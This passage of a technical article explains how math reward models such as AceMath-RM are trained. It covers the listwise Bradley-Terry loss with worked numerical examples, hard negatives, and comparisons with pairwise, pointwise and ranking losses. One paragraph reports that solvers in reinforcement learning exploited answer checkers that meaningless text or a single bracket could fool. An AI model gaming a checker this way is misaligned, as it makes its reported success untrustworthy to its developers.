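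Score-sorted sampling also makes AceMath-RM depend on Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the main model that Liu and colleagues compare it with. The labels still come from final answers, but correct solutions that Qwen's model scores low and incorrect ones that it scores high tend to drop out. AceMath-RM therefore trains mostly on comparisons that Qwen's model already gets right, and on few where the labels could correct that model's errors. Any systematic errors in Qwen's model may carry over. The 72B version of AceMath-RM nevertheless outscored Qwen's model on most test sets, so it did more than copy the ranking. Anyone who repeats the recipe needs an existing reward model that is good enough to sort the solutions, and has to run that model on every candidate.

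### Wrong solutions that look right

A candidate labelled incorrect can score high because the label is mistaken or because the solution is a hard negative, meaning it is wrong but convincing. Score-sorted sampling tends to remove hard negatives along with mislabelled solutions, leaving mostly obvious mistakes in the training data. This could hurt best-of-N selection, which fails when a wrong solution gets the highest score, because the reward model would have few convincing wrong solutions to learn from.

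Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested whether convincing wrong solutions are more useful than ordinary ones as rejected examples in preference training. This training makes a solver more likely to write the preferred solution of a pair and less likely to write the rejected one. To produce the convincing solutions, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write coherent solutions with wrong answers, basing part of its reward on a 4B reward model's scores. They then trained solvers with these solutions and, for comparison, with ordinary wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over seven test sets, five of them in mathematics.

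| Solver | Before preference training | Ordinary wrong solutions | Convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training with convincing wrong solutions improved all three solvers by about half a point or less, while training with ordinary ones made all three worse. Reward models might respond differently, and ordinary wrong solutions are clearly useful to them, since both Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM learned from such solutions.

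The 4B reward model offers more direct evidence. Di and colleagues trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss on ordinary correct and incorrect solutions, and it ranked 98.9% of about 14,000 such pairs correctly. Yet in one example it gave a correct solution 3.21, an ordinary wrong one −3.13 and a convincing wrong one 3.34. The convincing solutions were expected to score highly, because the model that wrote them was trained to get high scores. But the example shows that a reward model can rank ordinary pairs almost perfectly and still place a wrong solution first. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while the convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument. If all three solutions had been candidates for AceMath-RM's training lists, score-sorted sampling would have favoured the ordinary wrong one and probably discarded the convincing one.

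A second check of the final answers could separate hard negatives from mislabelled solutions. It would accept 45° when the reference answer is π/4, but still reject 83 when the reference is 67, even if the solution is persuasive. Huang and colleagues used a 1.5B language model trained to compare answers to recheck those that a rule-based checker had rejected. The share of correct answers that were accepted rose from 95.1% to 99.6% on MATH and from 87.7% to 97.6% on Skywork-OR1, and at least 98% of the accepted answers were correct. A developer could then keep the high-scoring solutions that fail both checks as hard negatives.

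The choice of checking model matters, since Gupta and Joshi cite one with 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) on MATH500. Huang and colleagues found that meaningless text or a single bracket could get wrong answers past such models. They saw solvers exploit this weakness during reinforcement learning, when the checker's output was the reward. The weakness should matter less for labelling a fixed set of solutions, because the solvers that wrote them were not trained against the checker.

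### Variety of style

Drawing on 14 solvers brings another risk, because style can reveal which model wrote a solution. Suppose a list draws equally on a strong solver that is right 80% of the time and a weak one that is right 20% of the time. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one comes from the strong solver and the incorrect one from the weak solver 64% of the time. The same solver wrote both in 32% of pairs, and in the remaining 4% the weak solver wrote the correct solution and the strong solver the incorrect one. A reward model that only recognised the strong solver's style, and guessed when the styles matched, would rank 80% of the pairs correctly without checking any mathematics. Recognising style would not help in ordinary best-of-N selection, where one solver writes all the candidates.

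Score-sorted sampling may strengthen this shortcut, since the lowest-scoring incorrect solutions probably come mostly from the weakest models. Liu and colleagues don't report which solvers' work ended up in the lists. They used many solvers to stop the reward model from favouring any one solver's style. Training on many styles can help the model handle unfamiliar ones, but style also predicts correctness whenever the solvers differ in ability. Yang and colleagues took their solutions from one family of models, which should reduce the differences in style within a list but gives the reward model less training on other solvers' writing.

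Liu and colleagues added two more sets of solutions to vary the style further. They had noticed that solvers write much shorter and simpler solutions when the prompt contains a few brief worked examples, as is customary for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. So they used such prompts to generate short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems. They also had the 1.5B, 7B and 72B versions of AceMath-Instruct answer 30,000 problems, because they built the reward model mainly to select among these models' solutions.

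They did not train a version without these additions, so the effect is unknown. The 72B AceMath-RM had its largest lead over Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B on the science and mathematics part of MMLU (87.0% against 84.2%), as one would expect if training on short solutions helped. But the 2,000 problems make up less than 1% of the training set, and the two reward models differ in other ways.

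## The listwise Bradley-Terry loss

Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM are both trained on lists of candidate solutions with the listwise Bradley-Terry loss. The loss compares the score of every correct solution in a list with that of every incorrect one and averages over these pairs, so it is small when the correct solutions score well above the incorrect ones.

### From one pair to a list

Take one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, with scores r_pos and r_neg. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correct solution wins the comparison with probability σ(r_pos − r_neg). Training should make this probability high, which is the same as making its negative logarithm low. The loss for the pair is therefore

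$$-\log \sigma(r_{pos} - r_{neg}) = \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{pos} - r_{neg})}\right),$$

where log is the natural logarithm. The two forms are equal by the definition of σ, and Lambert notes that both appear in the literature. With equal scores the loss is log 2, or 0.693. It is 0.007 if the correct solution leads by five points and 5.007 if it trails by five. Extending a large lead therefore gains almost nothing, while each further point of deficit costs about one more.

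A list of six solutions, k of them correct, contains k(6 − k) correct-incorrect pairs. The loss for the list is the mean over these pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \; \sum_{j \text{ incorrect}} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Training minimises the average of L over all lists. Each list needs only six scores, and computing L from them takes almost no time compared with running the backbone.

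Yang and colleagues print the loss in a slightly different form, which Liu and colleagues repeat:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rm}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \, E_{(x,\, y_{pos},\, y_{neg}) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{pos}) - r_\theta(x, y_{neg})\big)\right].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the problem, y_pos and y_neg for the two solutions, and E for the expectation, or average, over the training data D. The factor 1/(k(6 − k)) divides by the number of pairs in a list. If E meant the average over the pairs in one list, the formula would divide by that number twice, and problems would be weighted unequally. A list with one correct solution has five pairs and a list with three has nine, so the first would get 1.8 times as much weight as the second.

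The loss is most sensibly read as a sum over the pairs in a list, divided once by their number and then averaged over problems. E can also average over all the pairs in the training set, provided that the factor goes inside the average, since k differs from list to list. The pairs from each list then have a combined weight of one, and the result differs from the average of L only by a constant factor, which does not change which scores minimize the loss.

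### The InstructGPT design

The formula's odd notation comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, which Yang and colleagues cite for the loss. For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine responses at a time, which produced comparisons faster than showing them pairs. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9.

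The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response then appeared in K − 1 separate training examples, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They then grouped all the pairs from one request into a single batch element. The reward model scored each response once, the loss covered every pair, and all the comparisons contributed to the same parameter update. They divided the loss by the number of pairs so that a request with nine responses would not count six times as much as a request with four.

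Yang and colleagues kept this design but replaced the human ranking with correct and incorrect labels, which order fewer pairs. A full ranking of six solutions orders all 15 pairs, but with two correct and four incorrect solutions, the labels order only eight. The other seven pairs, one of two correct solutions and six of two incorrect ones, are ties. The InstructGPT researchers dropped ties, and the formula for binary labels also leaves them out of the sum.

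Correctness labels also always rank a correct solution above an incorrect one, so widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss. Human preferences can instead favor a finite gap, because people disagree. If three quarters of people prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest when the preferred response scores log 3, or about 1.1, higher, since σ(1.1) is about 0.75.

### A worked example

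Suppose a list contains two correct solutions, A and B, and four incorrect ones, W, X, Y and Z. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, and scores W, X, Y and Z at 1.0, 0, −1 and −1, respectively. The table shows the loss for each of the eight pairs.

| | W (1.0) | X (0) | Y (−1) | Z (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (2.0)** | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| **B (0.5)** | 0.974 | 0.474 | 0.201 | 0.201 |

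The eight numbers add up to 2.388, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.299. If all six scores were equal, the loss would be 0.693. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with W scoring half a point more than B, and that pair accounts for 41% of the total. Best-of-N would still succeed on this list because A has the highest score.

### The push on each score

Training lowers the loss by changing the scores, and the gradient shows how strongly each score affects it. For a single pair with gap Δ = r_pos − r_neg, the derivative of log(1 + e^(−Δ)) with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ). Here σ(−Δ) is the probability, under the model, that the incorrect solution wins. Each pair therefore pushes the correct solution up and the incorrect one down by the same amount, and the push is stronger the more the scores favour the wrong solution. Adding up the pairs gives

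$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{j \text{ incorrect}} \sigma(r_j - r_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = \frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{i \text{ correct}} \sigma(r_j - r_i)$$

for a correct solution i and an incorrect solution j. Training moves against the gradient, so a negative derivative means an upward push.

For B, the four terms are σ(0.5) = 0.622 against W, σ(−0.5) = 0.378 against X, and σ(−1.5) = 0.182 against each of Y and Z. They add up to 1.365, and an eighth of that is 0.171. The same calculation for the other solutions gives:

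| Solution | Label | Score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2.0 | up 0.060 |
| B | correct | 0.5 | up 0.171 |
| W | incorrect | 1.0 | down 0.111 |
| X | incorrect | 0 | down 0.062 |
| Y | incorrect | −1 | down 0.029 |
| Z | incorrect | −1 | down 0.029 |

The loss pushes hardest on the scores of B, the weak correct solution, and W, the strong incorrect one, so training concentrates on ranking mistakes without anyone having to select difficult pairs. The same rule makes mislabelled solutions harmful. If W were correct but the answer checker had rejected it, its score would receive the strongest downward push in the list.

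All six scores come from the same parameters, so a score may not move as its push alone would move it. For example, raising B may also raise W if the two solutions share most of their working. To find the change in each parameter, the software multiplies each solution's push by the parameter's effect on that solution's score, then adds the six results instead of going through the eight pairs separately.

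The upward and downward pushes each total 0.231, so the six derivatives sum to zero. In a one-layer scalar head, the gradient for the weights is the sum of the six final-token vectors, each multiplied by its own derivative. Anything the vectors have in common therefore cancels, and a feature equally present in all six, such as the topic of the problem, contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Constants, ties and weights

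The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all six would change nothing in either table. This is also why the upward and downward pushes on the scores balance.

A and B never appear in the same term, so the loss would also stay at 0.299 if they exchanged scores. Training still tends to bring the scores of correct solutions together. Here, B receives almost three times the push of A because its score is lower relative to those of the incorrect solutions.

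Dividing by k(6 − k) gives every problem the same weight in the average. The table shows the pushes when all six scores are equal, which is nearly the case at the start of training if the head's weights are close to zero.

| Correct solutions (k) | Pairs | Push up on each correct | Push down on each incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
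| 4 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

In every row, the upward pushes total 0.5, and so do the downward pushes. Without the division, a list with three correct solutions would count 1.8 times as much as a list with one. Each problem gets equal weight, but individual solutions do not. A lone correct solution gets three times the push of a correct solution in an evenly divided list, so a wrong label does the most damage when it makes a solution the only one labeled correct or the only one labeled incorrect. Later in training, a list that the model already ranks well contributes little, regardless of k, because all its pushes are small.

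### How far the scores can spread

Because a correct solution should always win, a model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show this in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* for the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs where one item is always better, assuming the model can produce any score.

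In the worked example, the misordered pair B and W prevents this. Doubling all six scores lowers the loss from 0.299 to 0.234, but tripling them gives 0.247, because the loss on B and W then grows by more than the losses on the other pairs shrink. If B scored above W, scaling up the scores would always lower the loss. Ranking mistakes, including those caused by wrong labels, therefore limit how far the scores spread, as does the length of training.

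In practice, a reward model cannot tell every correct solution from every incorrect one. For such a model, Pukdee and colleagues' analysis indicates that if the preferred and rejected items are drawn independently, the ideal score is the logarithm of a ratio plus a constant for each problem. The ratio is how common an item is among the preferred items divided by how common it is among the rejected ones. Candidate lists come close to meeting the independence condition, because knowing which correct solution was picked at random from a list gives little information about which incorrect one it will be compared with.

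For example, suppose 40% of the correct solutions to a problem and 10% of the incorrect ones include a check of the answer, and the reward model can detect no other difference. Solutions with a check should score log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, and solutions without one should score log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. The gap of 1.79 gives a probability of 0.857 that the solution with the check wins. This matches the true proportion. In 36% of correct-incorrect pairs, only the correct solution has a check, and in 6%, only the incorrect one does, so when exactly one solution has a check, it is the correct one with probability 0.36/0.42, or 0.857.

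The calculation does not use the share of solutions that are correct, so the ideal scores are the same whether the solver gets the problem right in 10% or 90% of its attempts. However, a solution with a check is far more likely to be correct at 90%.

### Centring the scores

Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the loss, so developers who want scores around zero have to center them separately. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers added a constant to the trained reward model's scores so that responses written by people averaged zero, before using the scores to train the language model. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the differences between problems.

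A penalty in the loss can act on each problem. Di and colleagues used one for the 4B reward model that helped them train a model to write convincing wrong solutions. Their loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{pos} - r_{neg}) + \lambda (r_{pos} + r_{neg})^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is zero when the two scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides. For A and W, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, it is 9λ. Lowering both scores by 1.5 would remove the penalty and leave the gap, and so the Bradley-Terry term, unchanged.

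Di and colleagues trained on pairs. If a developer averages the penalty over a whole list, it also pulls the scores of correct solutions towards one another, and does the same to incorrect ones. In the worked example, the average penalty is 2.25λ. Shifting all the scores down by half a point, which puts the midpoint between the average correct and incorrect scores at zero, reduces it to 1.25λ. No shift can remove the remainder, because it comes from the spread of scores within each group. Penalising only the square of the midpoint would centre the scores without this effect.

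Di and colleagues say the penalty makes high- and low-quality solutions easier to separate. Their trained model gives the two groups clearly different scores, but this does not show how it would have done without the penalty. Best-of-N does not need the penalty, and the published loss for Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM does not include one. Centring is more useful if a developer wants to accept or reject solutions by a fixed threshold, but even then the model has to place the midpoint correctly for a problem it has never seen.

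### What ranking research calls listwise

The name "listwise" can mislead readers who know the older research on ranking search results. *Learning to Rank* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2007) contrasted a pairwise approach, in which each training instance is a pair of objects, with a listwise approach, in which it is a list. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) defined a listwise loss as one that compares the predicted list with the true list. The listwise Bradley-Terry loss takes a whole list as its training example, but it is a sum of terms for separate pairs, so in ranking research it would count as a pairwise loss.

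The listwise Bradley-Terry loss is almost the same as the loss in RankNet, a method for ranking web pages that predates the reward models by well over a decade. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes how RankNet takes every pair of pages with different relevance labels for a query and applies the loss log(1 + e^(−Δ)) to the gap between their scores, up to a parameter that sets the steepness of the curve. The first version updated the model after each pair. Burges and his colleagues then noticed that they could sum the gradients for each page's score over all its pairs and update once per query. This reduced training time from roughly quadratic in the number of pages to roughly linear. The InstructGPT design has the same structure, with responses in place of pages.

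Burges also identified a weakness of such losses. RankNet in effect minimises the number of pairs in the wrong order, but people who search the web care mostly about the first few results. Its successor, LambdaRank, multiplies each pair's push by how much swapping the two items would change a chosen quality measure. Best-of-N is an extreme case, because only the top solution counts. In the worked example, swapping B with any incorrect solution would leave A on top, so LambdaRank would give those four pairs no push if its measure were best-of-N accuracy. The listwise Bradley-Terry loss gives B the strongest push in the list. This is probably still useful, because another sample of solutions to the same problem might contain one like B and none like A.

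### Losses on the whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The first choice picks one item from the whole list, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, the second picks one from those that remain, and so on. If r₁ to r₆ are the scores in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is

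$$P = \prod_{m=1}^{6} \frac{e^{r_m}}{e^{r_m} + e^{r_{m+1}} + \dots + e^{r_6}}.$$

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Xia and colleagues proposed a loss called ListMLE, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. ListNet, an earlier method by Cao and colleagues, compares a target distribution over all possible rankings with the predicted one. Six items have 720 rankings, so practical versions compare only each item's probability of ranking first.

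Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's loss does, gives more variable score estimates than using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood on the same large number of rankings. Both methods' estimates approach the true scores as the data grow. Splitting treats the pairs as independent, although they share items. In the worked example, multiplying the eight Bradley-Terry probabilities gives 0.092, while the Plackett-Luce probability that both correct solutions come before all the incorrect ones is 0.224.

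Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes complete rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model, and a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. Candidate lists don't have complete rankings, because each solution is only labelled correct or incorrect. With two correct and four incorrect solutions, 2! × 4! = 48 different orders agree with the labels, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them. Xia and colleagues had the same problem on a document-search benchmark with only three grades of relevance, and picked one of the permitted orders at random for each query.

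The random choice of order strongly affects the loss on a single list. For the six scores in the worked example, ListMLE gives 3.65 if the order is A, B, W, X, Y, Z, and 8.79 if it is B, A, Y, Z, X, W. Six equal scores would give 6.58, so with the second order the reward model has a higher loss than one that cannot distinguish the solutions. That order would also train it to put Y above W, although both are wrong. The effects of these arbitrary rankings partly cancel over many lists, but they add noise that the pairwise terms avoid. ListMLE still beat ListNet and another listwise method on the benchmark.

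A developer can remove the arbitrary choice by adding up the probabilities of all 48 orders. The sum is the 0.224 given above, and its negative logarithm is 1.50. This version of the loss fits binary labels. With only six solutions it takes little compute, because the order of the incorrect solutions cancels out, leaving only the orders of the correct ones to sum over.

### One correct solution against all the incorrect ones

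A simpler alternative lets each correct solution i compete with all the incorrect ones at once:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + \sum_{j \text{ incorrect}} e^{r_j}},$$

averaged over the correct solutions. The fraction is a softmax, which turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. With a single incorrect solution it reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair.

In the worked example, the exponentials of the four incorrect scores add up to 2.718 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368 = 4.454. A has an exponential of 7.389, so its probability of winning is 7.389/(7.389 + 4.454) = 0.624 and its loss is 0.472. B has an exponential of 1.649, so its probability is 1.649/(1.649 + 4.454) = 0.270 and its loss is 1.309. The average loss is 0.890.

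The table compares the losses on the six scores. The loss values are not directly comparable, so the last column gives each loss when all six scores are equal.

| Loss | Worked example | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise Bradley-Terry | 0.299 | 0.693 |
| Softmax, one correct against all incorrect | 0.890 | 1.609 |
| Plackett-Luce, summed over permitted orders | 1.495 | 2.708 |
| ListMLE, most favourable order | 3.649 | 6.579 |
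| ListMLE, least favourable order | 8.789 | 6.579 |

The softmax loss concentrates more of its downward push on the strongest wrong solution. W receives 61% of the downward push under the softmax loss and 48% under the listwise Bradley-Terry loss. If W scored 5.0 instead of 1.0, the shares would be 99% and 67%. The shares differ because the Bradley-Terry loss limits the push from each pair to one eighth in this list, so W receives at most a quarter in total. The softmax loss could therefore be better for best-of-N, which fails when a single wrong solution scores highest. It could also make training more sensitive to label errors, because a correct solution labelled incorrect is likely to be the highest-scoring one in its group.

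Leaving the other correct solutions out of the denominator also matters. A version of ListNet that gives A and B a target probability of one half each, and the incorrect solutions zero, includes all six solutions in the denominator. The predicted probability that A comes first is then 0.548, which is above its target, so training would lower the best correct solution's score.

Experiments give little evidence about which of these losses suits mathematics. Liu and colleagues compared the listwise Bradley-Terry loss with training on separate pairs and on single solutions, but not with a softmax or Plackett-Luce loss. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, compared several ranking losses, but on explanations of why one sentence does or does not follow from another. Each example had five explanations, ranging from a good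 one written by a person to nonsense. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a small language model reached 0.996 with ListNet, 0.856 with RankNet and 0.815 with a binary Bradley-Terry loss.

ListNet had an advantage there because each explanation had one of five graded target scores, and templates produced four of the grades, which made them easy to tell apart. Candidate lists labeled correct or incorrect have only two grades, with no order within either. Bailleux and colleagues found that listwise losses worked best when the grades were well separated, while pairwise losses were more robust to noisy human annotations.

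## Listwise compared with pairwise and pointwise training

Listwise, pairwise and pointwise training all use the same correctness labels. Pairwise training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to one correct-incorrect pair at a time, while pointwise training teaches the model to predict each solution's label separately. In the published comparisons for mathematics, listwise training takes much less compute than pairwise training and is about equally accurate. Models trained listwise are also slightly better at selecting correct solutions than models trained pointwise, but most of that evidence comes from single training runs.

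### Counting the passes

Nearly all the compute in training goes to running solutions through the backbone, forward to calculate the score and backward to find how each parameter affects it. Listwise training runs each of the six solutions in a list once. If pairwise training processes every correct-incorrect pair separately, it runs two solutions for each of the k(6 − k) pairs in a list with k correct solutions.

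| Correct solutions (k) | Pairs | Passes, listwise | Passes, separate pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 2 or 4 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 3.0 |

Running each pair separately therefore takes at most three times as many passes. The ratio grows with list length. If half of the n solutions in a list are correct, there are n²/4 pairs, and running them separately takes n/2 times as many passes. *HSRM*, which uses the same loss, sampled 64 solutions per training problem. If 32 of them are correct, there are 1,024 pairs, which would take 2,048 passes to run separately instead of 64.

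Scoring each solution once gives the same gradient because the loss depends on the parameters only through the six scores. For any parameter θ, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s=1}^{6} \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_s} \cdot \frac{\partial r_s}{\partial \theta}.$$

The second factor takes more compute than the first because it requires a backward pass. Solution B from the worked example is correct and appears in four pairs. Software that handles the pairs separately computes ∂r_B/∂θ four times, multiplies the results by 0.078, 0.047, 0.023 and 0.023, and adds them up. Listwise software first adds the four numbers to get 0.171, then computes ∂r_B/∂θ once.

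The two gradients match only if the parameters stay fixed while the software works through the pairs. If it updates the parameters after some of the pairs, B's score will have changed by the time B appears again. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also breaks the match, because B gets a slightly different score in each pass.

Listwise training needs more memory at once because the software must keep the intermediate results for all six solutions until it has computed the loss. A developer who lacks the memory can first score the six solutions without keeping those results, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each score, and then run the solutions again one by one with the backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra forward passes add about a third to the total. This total is still far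 less than the arithmetic needed to run nine pairs separately.

### The reported training times

Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training of the 7B AceMath-RM took 3.7 times as long as listwise training on the same 8 H100 processors. Most of the difference comes from the extra passes in pairwise training. It needs at most three times as many passes as listwise training, when a list has three correct solutions, and many lists came close to this maximum because the team balanced correct and incorrect solutions. Even at the maximum, the extra passes would not explain the full 3.7-fold difference.

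A second figure is harder to explain. After describing the two pointwise losses, Liu and colleagues mention 3.8 times the compute hours, apparently for pointwise training, and attribute this to the data having six solutions per problem. But pointwise training processes each of the six solutions once, as listwise training does, so it should take about the same compute.

Batching may explain part of the difference, because training updates the parameters once per batch. Liu and colleagues give a batch size of 256 but don't state whether that means 256 problems, pairs or single solutions. If it means 256 of whatever each loss treats as one example, the number of updates differs greatly between the methods. The table assumes three correct solutions in every list and two passes over the 356,000 problems.

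| Training | Examples per problem | Passes per problem | Updates | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 1 | 6 | 2,800 | 1 |
| Pairwise | 9 | 18 | 25,000 | 3.7 |
| Pointwise | 6 | 6 | 16,700 | 3.8 |

Every update has some fixed overhead, such as the time taken to combine the gradients from the eight processors. A processor also works less efficiently on one solution at a time than on six together. Both effects slow down pairwise and pointwise training.

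However, a single fixed overhead per example cannot explain both reported figures. If the overhead equaled about 0.8 of the time for one solution, pairwise training would take 3.7 times as long as listwise, but pointwise training would take only 1.6 times as long. If it equaled the time for 7.6 solutions, pointwise training would take 3.8 times as long as listwise, but pairwise training would take 6.4 times as long. Either the runs differed in some other way, perhaps in how many solutions each processor handled at once or in how much padding the batches contained, or the 3.8 does not refer to pointwise training, since the sentence reporting it is ambiguous.

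The saving over separate pairs is reliable because it follows from the arithmetic. Pointwise training should take about as long as listwise training if the software batches single solutions efficiently, so the 3.8 figure is not a good reason to expect pointwise training to be slow.

### Accuracy with four losses

Liu and colleagues also compared the resulting reward models. The figures are again best-of-8 accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven test sets of their benchmark, AceMath-RewardBench.

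| Loss | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Listwise Bradley-Terry | 67.41 | 69.53 |
| Pairwise Bradley-Terry | 67.33 | not reported |
| Cross-entropy classification | 66.93 | 68.66 |
| Squared-error regression | 66.79 | not reported |

Listwise and pairwise training differ by only 0.08 points on the average over seven test sets. A gain of 0.56 points on one set is enough to produce that difference, which on Minerva Math means one or two more correct answers out of 272. Listwise training beat classification by 0.48 points at 7B and 0.87 at 72B, and it beat regression by 0.62. Its 0.48-point lead over classification at 7B is as large as the gain from the better backbone at that size, but less than a quarter of the gain from moving to 72B.

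Each figure comes from one trained model. A second run with the same loss would start from different random weights in the scalar head and probably use the problems in a different order, so its accuracy would differ a little.

If repeated runs with the same loss have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s, even when the two losses are equally good. Nobody has published s for these models. If it is 0.2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the 0.08-point gap is well within the noise, the 0.48-point gap is 1.7 standard deviations and the 0.87-point gap is about three. If s is 0.4, even the largest gap is only 1.5 standard deviations. Establishing a true difference of 0.08 points with s = 0.2 would take about 50 runs of each loss, which would bring the standard error down to half that difference.

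The direction of the results is more informative than their size. If the loss made no difference, both Bradley-Terry models would beat both pointwise models at 7B one time in six. The listwise model would also win at 72B in half of those cases, so the full pattern would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The pattern is moderate evidence that comparing solutions during training helps.

Even a real gap might come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rather than from the losses themselves. Liu and colleagues list one learning rate for each model size. If the pointwise run made six times as many updates at the same rate, the rate may have suited it less well. Tuning the rate separately for each loss would show whether the rate explains the gap.

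Training on comparisons also worked better in studies of other reward models. *HSRM* tested the all-pairs Bradley-Terry loss against cross-entropy and ListMLE, which needs a complete ranking, and the all-pairs loss did better on both GSM8K and MATH500. Its scorer has only about 2 million parameters and takes vectors from a frozen solver as input, so the result may not hold for a reward model whose whole backbone is trained.

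*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) compared two verifiers for programming problems, one trained with cross-entropy and the other with a Bradley-Terry loss. Both were trained on programs sampled from a 1B Llama model and labelled as correct or incorrect. The Bradley-Terry verifier consistently chose better programs on two benchmarks, across different numbers of samples. However, the training set had only 374 problems, which could give an unusually large advantage to a loss that is less prone to overfitting.

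### Repeated solutions and overfitting

Yang and colleagues write that the listwise approach "enhances both training efficiency and effectiveness" compared with splitting each list into pairs. The pass counts support the efficiency claim, but Yang and colleagues report no experiment to support the effectiveness claim, and the 0.08-point gap for AceMath-RM is almost no evidence for it.

The claim may derive from InstructGPT, whose reward model overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs. Grouping the pairs by request gave much better accuracy and a lower loss on held-out comparisons. With nine responses to a request, each response appeared eight times in one pass through the shuffled data, much like eight passes through a dataset without repeats. Comparisons for the same request are also strongly correlated, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated comparisons.

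Shuffled pairs from a maths list repeat solutions less often. If k of the six solutions in a list are correct, each correct solution appears in 6 − k pairs and each incorrect one in k pairs. Each solution therefore appears three times if three are correct. If only one is correct, it appears five times and each incorrect solution appears once, which makes the correct solution the easiest to memorise.

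AceMath-RM also had much more training data than the InstructGPT reward model (356,000 problems compared with 33,000 requests), although the models were similar in size (7 and 6 billion parameters). Its labels came from a program rather than from people who often disagreed, so they probably contained less noise for the model to memorise. These differences could explain why pairwise training hardly reduced AceMath-RM's accuracy.

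Another possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues kept the pairs from each problem together in a batch. They do not state whether they did this or scattered the pairs across the dataset. If they kept them together, the pairwise gradient was nearly the same as the listwise one, so the two models should perform almost identically and the comparison would not test for overfitting on shuffled pairs.

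### What a pointwise loss has to learn

Pointwise classification treats σ(r) as the probability that a solution is correct. The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r) for a correct solution and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. Its derivative with respect to the score is σ(r) − y, where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, so the push on a score depends only on that score and the solution's label. For the six solutions of the worked example, the table compares the pushes from the listwise loss with those from the cross-entropy loss averaged over the list.

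| Solution | Label | Score | Listwise push | Cross-entropy push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 2.0 | up 0.060 | up 0.020 |
| B | correct | 0.5 | up 0.171 | up 0.063 |
| W | incorrect | 1.0 | down 0.111 | down 0.122 |
| X | incorrect | 0 | down 0.062 | down 0.083 |
| Y | incorrect | −1 | down 0.029 | down 0.045 |
| Z | incorrect | −1 | down 0.029 | down 0.045 |

The listwise pushes on the six scores add up to zero. The cross-entropy pushes add up to 0.212 downwards, because the predicted probabilities of the six solutions sum to about 3.3 when only two solutions are correct. Part of the cross-entropy training signal therefore lowers all six scores together. Features that the solutions share, such as the topic of the problem, cancel in the listwise gradient for the scalar head but not in the cross-entropy gradient, so the model trained with cross-entropy learns to associate them with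 a low chance of success.

Squared-error regression fits the score itself to the label, with the loss (r − y)². If a correct solution scores 2.0, training pushes its score down towards 1, even if it is already the highest in the list. This correction does not help best-of-N selection. It may be one reason why regression had the lowest accuracy of the four losses, although it was only 0.14 points below classification.

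To see how difficulty enters the score, return to the example in which 40% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones include a check of the answer, and the model can detect nothing else. The ideal Bradley-Terry scores were 1.39 with a check and −0.41 without one, whatever the solver's success rate. The ideal classification score is the logarithm of the odds of being correct, which Bayes' rule gives as

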